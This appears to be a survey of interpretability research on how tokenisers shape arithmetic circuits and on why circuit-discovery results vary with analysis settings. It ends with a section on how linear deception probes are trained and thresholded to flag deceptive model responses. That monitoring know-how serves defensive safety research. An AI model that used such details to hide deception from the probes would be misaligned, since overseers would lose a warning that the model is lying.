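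| Inputs | Answer | Accuracy | Digits a probe could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | Units |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | Units |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | All three, units less clearly |

Probe results split cleanly by the models' answer format. In models that output the answer digit by digit, probes for the tens and hundreds digits scored between 10% and 18%, where chance is 10%. These models seem to compute one digit at a time, though a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent.

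The accuracies are weaker evidence that input format hardly matters. Among models that wrote whole numbers, reading digits instead of whole numbers raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%. The two mixed designs did about equally well, and their best checkpoints came from runs with ten times the learning rate of the main comparison. Training settings may therefore affect how unreliable whole-number answers are.

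Real language models write numbers in the normal order. When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in that order, models that wrote digit by digit had to anticipate carries, and probes could partly recover later digits. The input format now mattered: probes for the second digit scored 29% when the model read digits and 69% when it read whole numbers, and probes for the third digit scored 13% and 56%. The finding that only the answer format shapes the internals therefore holds for reversed addition, where no model needs to look ahead, but not for addition in the normal order.

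*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that single-digit tokens consistently beat ordinary subword tokens in small language models trained from scratch, but make sequences longer.

Few researchers report how their models split numbers. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from four language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 (about 9%) did so, while 83 (69%) compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the difference had a negligible or decisive effect on any of those comparisons.

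### A periodic spectrum and a readable remainder

Digits are one way to describe what a model stores about a number. Another is by patterns that repeat as one counts upwards. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for such patterns in token embeddings. If v(n) is the embedding vector of the number n, and N numbers have their own token, the strength of the pattern at frequency ν is the squared length of

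F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ v(n) · exp(−2πiνn), for n from 0 to N − 1

A peak at ν = 1/10 means that the embeddings contain a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. The researchers found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, models that aren't transformers, and older word vectors. Counts of how often each number occurs in the training text have the same peaks, presumably because people favour round numbers, so a peak may show only that the embeddings reflect how common each number is.

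A more useful property is whether a linear classifier can read the remainder of n from its embedding. For division by 10, the remainder is the last digit. Fu and colleagues score this for each divisor T as

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

which is 0 at chance and 100% for a perfect classifier. They prove that a periodic peak is necessary for a readable remainder but doesn't guarantee one. Their counterexample places every number on a line. For T = 2 it is

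v(n) = A · (n mod 2) + B · ⌊n/2⌋

where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. Take the numbers from 0 to 999, with A = 1. If B = 0.001, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.5 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.5, so a cut at 0.75 separates them. If B = 10, the points run 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21 and so on, and no single cut sorts more than 50.1% of them correctly. The strength at period 2 is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the gap between the average even number and the average odd one.

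Trained networks can also show strong periodic peaks in their number representations without the digits being readable from them. Fu and colleagues trained several architectures on the same 10 billion tokens of text with the Llama 3 tokeniser. For reading the last digit, a transformer reached κ = 85%. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a stronger peak at period 10 but scored at chance. Adding residual connections to the LSTM raised its κ to 39%. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the numbers' overall frequencies, the transformer's peaks survived but its readability fell to chance.

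In eight released models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, κ was above 98% for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. This measurement needs a separate token for each number, and Gemma 2 and Qwen have no embedding for a number such as 347. The agreement across models therefore covers only those whose tokenisers give each number its own token.

### Models trained on addition alone

Fu and colleagues then trained 300-million-parameter transformers only on addition, using tokens of up to three digits. They ran two seeds with each of two optimisers, AdamW and the newer Muon.

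With numbers of up to nine digits, which take up to three tokens, both optimisers produced peaks at the expected periods and almost perfectly readable remainders. When sums were at most 999, so that every number and answer was a single token, Muon produced peaks at unrelated periods. With AdamW, one seed suddenly began to solve unseen problems late in training and the other never did. Remainders stayed nearly unreadable.

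The researchers explain this by what the model must compute for each output token. In 347,231 + 452,900 = 800,131, the last token is 131, which is the remainder when 231 + 900 = 1,131 is divided by 1,000. That remainder also determines the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. A sum that fits in a single token never exceeds 999, so the model doesn't need to compute a remainder. These models also use the same matrix to read and write tokens, so what the outputs require directly shapes the embeddings.

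This explanation assumes that the tokens line up from the right. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, GPT-style tokenisers group digits from the left, which splits 1337 into 133 and 7 and breaks the alignment.

The nine-digit and three-digit experiments differ in more than tokenisation. There are only about 500,000 three-digit problems, and the models trained on them roughly 1,000 times over. A fairer comparison used six-digit addition throughout and changed the tokeniser. With three-digit tokens, large numbers took two tokens, and the model learned both the periodic spectrum and the readable remainders. With six-digit tokens, most numbers took one token, and the model learned neither.

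This is the best evidence that the tokeniser determines whether the codes emerge, but there is another possible explanation. Six-digit tokens require a vocabulary of about a million numbers, so each one appears far less often in training, and the model may lack the codes because it never learned to add.

Changing the number base also raises a problem for the wrap-round argument. Addition in base 15 gave readable remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15, as expected. Addition in base 16 gave none, and its peaks fell at arbitrary periods. The argument predicts a code with period 2 in base 16, because a number's last digit determines whether it is odd or even. Fu and colleagues suggest that a base helps only if it splits into factors with no common divisor greater than 1, such as 2 × 5 or 3 × 5.

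When each answer was a single token, Baeumel and colleagues could read every digit from their models, but Fu and colleagues could not read the last digit from theirs. Baeumel and colleagues probed the residual stream at the "=" sign, where the model is forming the answer to a particular sum, while Fu and colleagues probed the fixed embedding of each number. Baeumel and colleagues also probed only their most accurate checkpoints. Both studies found that single-token answers made training less reliable across seeds.

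### The helix account

Before these experiments, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had used periodic codes to explain how pretrained models add. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, whose answers are single tokens in all three models. They described the residual stream at a number a as

v(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

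Here C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The first of the nine terms rises steadily while the other eight trace circles, so together they form a kind of helix.

Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses a helical representation of numbers to add by running it on a sum with the wrong first number and patching in the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for patching in the real activation and only 3.1 for a polynomial with nine terms. This is stronger evidence than a peak in a spectrum because it shows that the model's answer depends on the helix.

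How GPT-J uses these helices to add is less certain. Attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model combines the two helices by adding angles, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition, but they could not isolate that step.

The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, which they tentatively attribute to its gated feed-forward layers. They add that a model such as Gemma 2 9B must use other algorithms as well to combine separate digits into a number. Their evidence therefore supports a helix only for numbers that fit in one token.

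### Digit circuits in Llama 3 and Gemma 2

In *Modular Arithmetic*, an earlier study of pretrained models, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of neurons that each handle one digit of the answer. They scored every neuron by how well its activation distinguished the sub-problems in one digit position, such as 7 + 1 in the units. Neurons that scored above a threshold formed the circuit for that position.

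They then swapped activations between two sums. If the units circuit in 347 + 231 = 578 receives its activations from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer should become 573. The table shows how often a swap produced exactly the intended answer, across 200 pairs of additions without carries.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
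| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

All three models have multi-digit tokens, so their tokenisers don't force them to treat digits separately. The activation swaps often failed, though, and the researchers report the best of seven thresholds for each circuit, which probably makes the results look better than they are. The circuits are also large, with about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer of Llama 3 8B belonging to one of them. When the new activations came from a sum with a carry, the swap usually changed the target digit without passing the carry on, so the model seems to handle carries elsewhere.

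In Gemma 2 9B, the hundreds circuit took up 70% to 90% of the neurons per layer before the model produced the first digit. A tens circuit appeared in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank, and there was no units circuit. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that digit circuits exist whichever way a model splits numbers. That is true in the loose sense that both kinds of model have neurons specialised by digit position, but they differ in which circuits are active before they produce the first digit.

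The difference fits the later experiments with small models. A model that outputs 578 as a single token must compute all three digits at once, while one that outputs 5 first must start with the hundreds digit and an estimate of whether the tens will carry. But Gemma 2 is the only model in the comparison that splits numbers into digits, and it also differs from the others in training data and architecture.

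The helix and the digit circuits may be two descriptions of the same computation, since the period-10 part of the helix encodes the units digit. Baeumel and colleagues also found a neuron in Llama 3 8B's units circuit that responds to whether the result is even, which a period-2 code also represents. Neither study tests the connection directly.

### Beyond arithmetic

Tokenisers affect other interpretability findings too, but there is little evidence on this. Wang and colleagues, who mapped how a small model's heads divide up different kinds of token, say that spaces matter in their results partly because of the tokeniser. They had cut its vocabulary from 50,000 tokens to 5,000, which left many spaces as separate tokens. Neurons tied to a single token were the most common kind of universal neuron in GPT-2, and a model whose tokeniser lacks that token can't have an exact counterpart to the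 neuron.

Researchers can now test this better with 14 language models that Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) released in *TokSuite*. The models share an architecture, data mixture and training length but use different tokenisers. Each has about a billion parameters outside its embeddings. The vocabularies range from 259 tokens, for a model that reads single bytes, to more than 256,000. Where two vocabularies share a token, both models start training with the same vector for it.

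The set includes the tokenisers of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. A researcher could therefore look for digit circuits in models that split numbers differently, without differences in training data confounding the comparison. Altıntaş and colleagues left harder mathematics out of their benchmark after seeing inconsistent performance at this scale, so the models might first need extra training on addition.

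Even these models differ in more than how they tokenise numbers, because real tokenisers also vary in vocabulary size, algorithm and treatment of spaces. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so the amount of text varied, from about 100 gigabytes for the byte model to 471 for the one with Gemma 2's tokeniser. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) note in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* that vocabulary size alone makes the total parameter count range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion.

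The results so far concern behaviour. Altıntaş and colleagues tested the models on questions with typing errors, unusual characters and other changes that alter the tokens. On average, the models lost 17% to 27% of their accuracy, depending on the tokeniser. With the Llama 3.2 tokeniser, a 300-million-parameter model lost 26% and a 7-billion-parameter model lost 22%, so scale helped only a little. Lopardo and colleagues found that the 14 models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks differed by 4.5 percentage points. Across 159 models from three collections, they also found no tokeniser property that reliably predicts performance.

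Some of a tokeniser's apparent effect can come from how it is measured. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports on 123 models with 54 tokenisers. In every language, changing the tokeniser altered bits per byte (total prediction loss divided by text length) more than changing the seed did.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte favours some tokenisers before a model has learned anything. A model that guesses evenly among 256 single bytes scores 8 bits per byte. One that guesses evenly among 65,536 tokens averaging 4 bytes each scores 16 bits per token, or 4 bits per byte.

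Schaeffer and Koyejo also analyse TokEval, a collection of models covering 85 tokenisers, all starting from the same 24-layer network and trained on the same documents in the same order. This removes the problem of unequal text. On four benchmarks, however, the spread of scores across tokenisers was only 1.2 to 2.4 times the variation between repeated runs. If internal measurements are as noisy, comparing circuits or features across these models will need several seeds for each tokeniser.

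## One circuit under different analysis settings

Two people looking for a circuit in the same model can report different components if they choose different prompts, kinds of ablation, scores or cut-offs.

Most tests of how analysis settings affect a circuit use the "John and Mary" task from earlier sections, known as the indirect object task. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for this task by hand in GPT-2 small. Its main steps are the ones that lasted through training in Pythia models.

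### How software finds a circuit and scores it

Automated methods treat the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and feed-forward layers, plus the input embedding and the output. An edge runs from one node to another if the second can read what the first wrote to the residual stream. A circuit is a subset of these edges. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer *b* (counting from 0) has 1 + 13*b* possible sources, the embedding and the 13 components of each earlier layer. Each source has separate edges to the head's queries, keys and values, so the heads receive 31,320 edges in total. The feed-forward layers receive another 1,014 and the output 157. The total is 32,491, the number Mahale (2026) uses in *Explanation Multiplicity*.

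The best-known search method, ACDC, removes edges one at a time:

1. Pair each prompt with an altered one that lacks the clue, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, Anna gave a drink to".
2. Starting near the output, replace what one edge carries with its value on the altered prompt.
3. If the model's output changes by less than a threshold, delete the edge for good.
4. Go on to the next edge, with all earlier deletions still in place.

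Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster. It scores every edge at once using the gradient estimate from attribution patching, then keeps the edges with the largest scores. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

To score a circuit, researchers run the model with every edge outside the circuit fixed at its value on the altered prompt. Let M be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", x₁ the original prompt and x₀ the altered one. A common score, which Wu and colleagues use, is

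faithfulness = [M_circuit(x₁) − M(x₀)] / [M(x₁) − M(x₀)]

If M rises from 0 to 4 in the full model and from 0 to 3.6 in the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9.

In 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues compared ways of measuring faithfulness. According to Mahale's summary, they found that seemingly insignificant changes to the method changed the scores a lot, so a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. One such choice is which edges to keep when testing a circuit. A strict test keeps only the selected edges, while a looser, more common test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. When Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the same set of edges in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher under the looser test.

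Faithfulness scores on a single prompt can also be misleading. For one subject-verb prompt, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit with 31 edges scored within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but adding more edges moved the score to about 80 away from it. They trace most such extremes to prompts on which the full model's output hardly changes, so the formula divides by a number close to zero.

### Fifteen thousand analyses of one task

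In an August 2026 experiment, Mahale varied seven analysis choices together on GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. Runs using one of the seven search objectives always crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of options. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the rule for setting the circuit's size. The other 7,561 each produced one circuit.

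Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, which requires documentation of a high-risk system's general logic. The claim stated whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. With nine possible claims, the disagreement rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

where n_c is the number of analyses that gave claim *c* and N is 7,561. F is the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, give different claims. It came to 73.2%, and it could not have exceeded about 89% with nine claims. The most common claim (early layers, distributed) covered 41.1% of the analyses, far short of the 80% that even the most lenient version of Mahale's filing rule requires. The next most common (late layers, sparse) covered 28.5%.

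Agreeing on one choice in advance would not have helped much.

| Choice | Options | Disagreement if all analysts choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 6 that ran | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of altered prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 2 | 72.3% |
| Seed | 5 | 73.1% |

The seed has almost no effect, but here it only selects which prompts the analysis uses. The experiment involved no retrained models.

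The circuits themselves also differed, with a median overlap of 4% of edges. They ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit can't overlap with a 10,000-edge circuit by more than 0.1%, even if the larger contains the smaller. From the sizes Mahale reports, about 47% of all pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, whichever edges they contained. The median therefore mainly shows that different settings produce circuits of very different sizes.

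Size also affects the claims, since the two most common ones describe a large circuit and a small one. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with equal numbers of edges, disagreement fell to 27.1%. The remaining disagreement is about where in the model the behaviour happens, which is harder to excuse. The average also hides a difference between small and large circuits. With the size label left in the claim, equal-sized circuits of up to 2,000 edges disagreed in 34% to 58% of pairs, while those of 5,000 or 10,000 edges always agreed. A circuit of 10,000 edges covers nearly a third of the graph, so it would be surprising if two of them disagreed on such a coarse question.

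At equal sizes, and with the size label included, the circuits still disagreed less often than random sets of edges, in 27.5% of pairs compared with 42.3%. The random sets looked more consistent when sizes were not matched, but only because any large random set touches every component and so always leads to the same claim.

The 73.2% figure applies to two analysts who choose settings at random from the grid. Real analysts tend to follow a library's defaults or a well-known paper, so they may agree more often. Discarding some analyses also skewed the result, because 52% of the surviving circuits came from one metric, instead of the planned 25%. That metric measures how much damage removing the circuit does. The result also covers only one model and one task. When the paper appeared, Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it.

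### Noisy scores and arbitrary choices

Some of the instability comes from variation across prompts, before any circuit is selected. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. An edge's effect typically varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP's gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over more prompts reduces the effect of this variation, but edges close to the cut-off will still move in and out of the circuit.

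Rerunning the search on 100 datasets drawn with replacement from the original prompts gave circuits with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. The overlap was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrases. Drawing with replacement gave less stable circuits, but it also leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so each dataset contains less information than a fresh one.

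The lowest overlaps in this study should be interpreted cautiously. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, two versions of the search shared only 7% of their edges on the indirect object task, but the circuits had just six and nine edges, so this is one shared edge out of 14 distinct edges. All the circuits for this task also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Since they explained the model poorly, there is no reason to expect them to agree with each other.

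A better estimate of each edge's effect can reduce the noise. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, changes how EAP-IG combines its gradients. Let an edge's activation take the values a⁰, a¹, …, aᴷ as the input moves from the altered prompt to the original in K steps, and let gᵏ be the gradient at the start of each step. Then

EAP-IG score = (aᴷ − a⁰) · average of gᵏ

CEAP score = Σ gᵏ · (aᵏ⁺¹ − aᵏ)

Suppose an activation is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 10 at the end, and the output rises by 5 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The true effect is 5. The gradients in the two halves are 5 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, which gives 2.5 × 10 = 25. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in activation over that half and adds the results, which gives 5 × 1 + 0 × 9 = 5.

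Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly when the output is a simple sum of separate branches, while EAP-IG does not always do so. They then drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful.

CEAP did not solve the problem of wording. Wu and colleagues searched for a circuit on each subject-verb prompt separately in GPT-2 small, and the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, so a search that averages over templates mixes them together. In one case, they patched a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt into the model's run on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. Models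 trained to have few non-zero weights didn't clearly do better, because circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks.

The search itself can involve arbitrary choices. ACDC has to visit the heads within a layer in some order, and it normally uses their index numbers, which have no meaning. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changed only this order. Their circuits for the indirect object task averaged 353 edges, with 174 edges appearing in every run and 608 in at least one. When they used zero ablation instead of values from an altered prompt, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and only 302 edges appeared in every run.

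Redundancy can produce this result. If either of two edges is enough for the task, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Reversing the order changes which edge stays in the circuit, and the output of either run doesn't show that the deleted edge would have worked too.

The circuit found also depends on the goal of the search. Chen and colleagues ran another method, edge pruning, with two goals. When circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap between any two was 0.34. When they only had to give the right name, a looser goal that more circuits satisfy, the lowest overlap was 0.06.

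### Ablation values, number formats and code

Whether a component seems to matter can depend on the value that replaces its activation. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affect its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the same 12 activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Each neuron's activation is nearly the same on every question, so the model depends on these activations but doesn't use them to tell Paris from Stockholm. An analyst who used only zero ablation and a random control could easily have mistaken the neurons for a "Paris circuit".

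Number format can also limit which effects a researcher can detect. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that saves memory. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. Yavuz repeated some measurements in bfloat16 with a different batch size and without reusing cached results. With the same weights, prompts and neurons, the largest change in the effects was 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. That is small compared with an intervention that shifts a logit by 4, but it could hide the effect of a single neuron or edge. Yavuz reran the capital-city study in 32-bit precision for this reason. Two answers also often tied exactly in bfloat16, so the results can depend on whether a tie counts as a changed answer.

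Software is another source of differences. The search objective that crashed in Mahale's experiment failed inside the library's own code, on that library's standard task. Makou and colleagues abandoned the original ACDC code because its metric broke down on Pythia models, and used another implementation. They also found that, at equal circuit sizes in the four larger Pythia models, ACDC's circuits solved 88% to 96% of the prompts and EAP-IG's solved 2% to 15%. Two tools may therefore disagree only because one of them failed.

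### When one network has thousands of valid explanations

Better estimates and tested code would remove some of these differences, but they would not help if several explanations satisfy the criteria equally well even with unlimited data. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the criteria. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to check exhaustively.

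Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR without error.

Each of these circuits also had many interpretations. The researchers looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such that the gates together compute XOR and agree with the activations. For example, suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if the analyst counts anything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. Both readings are correct, and the choice affects how the analyst reads the next layer. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

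Starting from the algorithm did not give a unique answer either. The researchers took two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A mapping from steps to neurons counted only if changing a step always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. They found 159 such mappings, covering both algorithms.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with hidden layers of two neurons to 910,000 in networks with hidden layers of five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers alone.

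These are toy networks, and a language model can't be searched this way. Some of the interpretations might also fail a stricter test, such as one requiring every part of the network to have a role in the explanation. Still, the example rules out the common inference that a circuit must be the only one if it reproduces the behaviour perfectly and its interpretation fits every activation, because there may be thousands of such circuits.

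### Different edges, possibly the same mechanism

Makou and colleagues argue that circuits with different edges usually describe the same mechanism. They studied five Pythia models, which read five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and had to predict the target. They varied how common the words were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed set. For each model, they ran ACDC on three separate datasets for each of these five word sets, which gave 75 circuits in total.

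In Pythia-1.4B, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.39, and pairs from different bands had 0.37. Yet a circuit tested on a different dataset from the same band kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy, on average, in every model. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy. Edges found in only one condition recovered no accuracy by themselves. When added to the edges common to all five conditions, they helped almost equally with every kind of word.

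In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words solved 92% of prompts with common words, but circuits found with common words solved only 72% of prompts with rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words contain more edges.

Chen and colleagues go further, concluding from GPT-2 that a task has many distinct mechanisms. They searched for a circuit for the indirect object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit produced the right name on every prompt. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Removing either circuit reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names.

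The last result complicates the claim that both circuits are active whenever the model does the task. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model fails. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. In both cases, the two circuits are not independent mechanisms working in parallel.

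A much smaller circuit from the same study shows how a subnetwork can succeed in an unusual way. Its three edges connect the input to the first feed-forward layer, that layer to the values of one head in layer 10, and that head to the output. Alone, the circuit chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Because nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, the head has to attend equally to every position, so it can do little more than add up what each word contributes. The repeated name, "John", contributes twice, so if the head lowers the score of names it reads, "Mary" scores higher than "John". That would be a real property of the weights, but the full model may solve the task differently.

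*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this kind of risk directly by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they didn't affect normal behaviour. Liu and Chen then trained an intervention to change the pronoun a model predicts after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". For the more easily detected kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the intervention's successes depended mostly on the added pathways. Training can settle on any route that produces the right output, including routes the model never normally uses. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range, so the problem may be uncommon there, though this check can miss routes on which every neuron stays within its range.

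### Why the evidence seems to conflict

Mahale addresses Makou and colleagues' argument directly. If the circuits in the grid were versions of one mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts, but κ was only 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit gets right barely helps predict which ones another gets right. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not different descriptions of the same mechanism.

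Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, but they did not correct this figure for chance. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of prompts. At an accuracy of 96%, they agree on 92%. The reported range almost exactly matches these chance levels, so κ might be close to zero for these circuits too, despite the high agreement. The better evidence for a common mechanism is that the circuits transfer and that their shared edges account for nearly all of their performance.

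| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a word from a repeated sequence | Indirect object |
| What varied | The prompts | Seven analysis choices |
| Circuit size | Similar within each model | 10 to 10,000 edges |
| Circuit accuracy | 88–96% in the four larger models | 51–95%, depending on size |
| Main evidence on function | Transfer and a shared core | κ = 0.015 |

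The two studies also compared different kinds of circuits. Makou and colleagues used one method with one threshold per model, and nearly all their circuits performed well. Many of Mahale's smallest circuits were right about half the time, which is what guessing between two names would achieve. Two circuits that can't do the task have no mechanism for it to share. This can only be part of the explanation, because κ stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy was high.

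Circuits can have a low κ at high accuracy even if the model uses a single mechanism. Suppose the full model combines ten partly redundant signals about which name is repeated, and each circuit keeps a different seven. Both circuits would approximate the same computation and be right on most prompts, but they would fail on different ones, depending on which signals they lack. Mahale would then be right that one circuit can't replace another for predicting failures, and Makou and colleagues would be right that different edges don't imply different mechanisms.

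In Yavuz's second experiment, small models answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. In most cases, the model switched to the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to cause the switch in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed the answer in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

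The neurons' effects roughly added up, so this doesn't require two separate mechanisms. The number of neurons needed depended on how far the model was from changing its answer. If the right answer leads by 3 logits and each neuron removes 0.8, any four neurons are enough, and 12 neurons contain three separate groups of four. If the lead is 6, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. Yavuz found separate subsets for 13 of the 15 questions where the lead was below 4 logits and for 4 of the 13 where it was larger, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data. Whether a group of neurons appears unique can therefore depend on how confident the model is in a particular answer.

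Comparing edges or errors may be the wrong way to decide whether two mechanisms match. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require a description of the mechanism. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Their score, called congruity, is near 1 when the other model is closer about half the time, meaning the two are indistinguishable, and 0 when a model is always closer to its own variant.

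The test worked on small transformers that Sun and Toneva had built to run six known algorithms for the same problem. On the indirect object task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier manual studies had also found that the two families use different circuits. But models in the same family share training data and design, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differ. The test also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so an analyst who starts from a different circuit may get a different score.

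A more direct way to settle the dispute would be to select Mahale's circuits that are similar in size and highly accurate, then test them as Makou and colleagues did. If a small set of edges shared by most of the circuits accounted for nearly all of their performance, the remaining differences would come mainly from the analysis. If each circuit needed its own edges, the case for several mechanisms in one model would be much stronger.

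## Deception probes and other safety readings on changed models

A circuit is meant to explain a behaviour, but a safety team may only need a warning that something is wrong. A deception probe turns a model's activations into a single score for each response. It takes little compute to run, and developers would like to keep using it when they update or replace the model.

### How a deception probe works

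The best-known recipe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who applied it to Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train such a probe:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Present it twice as the model's own answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
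3. Record the residual stream at one layer for the tokens of the answer. Leave out the last five, so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Fit a logistic regression that separates the two sets of activations. This gives a direction *w* and an offset *b*.

The probe scores each activation *x* as *w*·*x* + *b* and averages the scores over the tokens of a response. It flags the response if the average is above a chosen threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary conversations.

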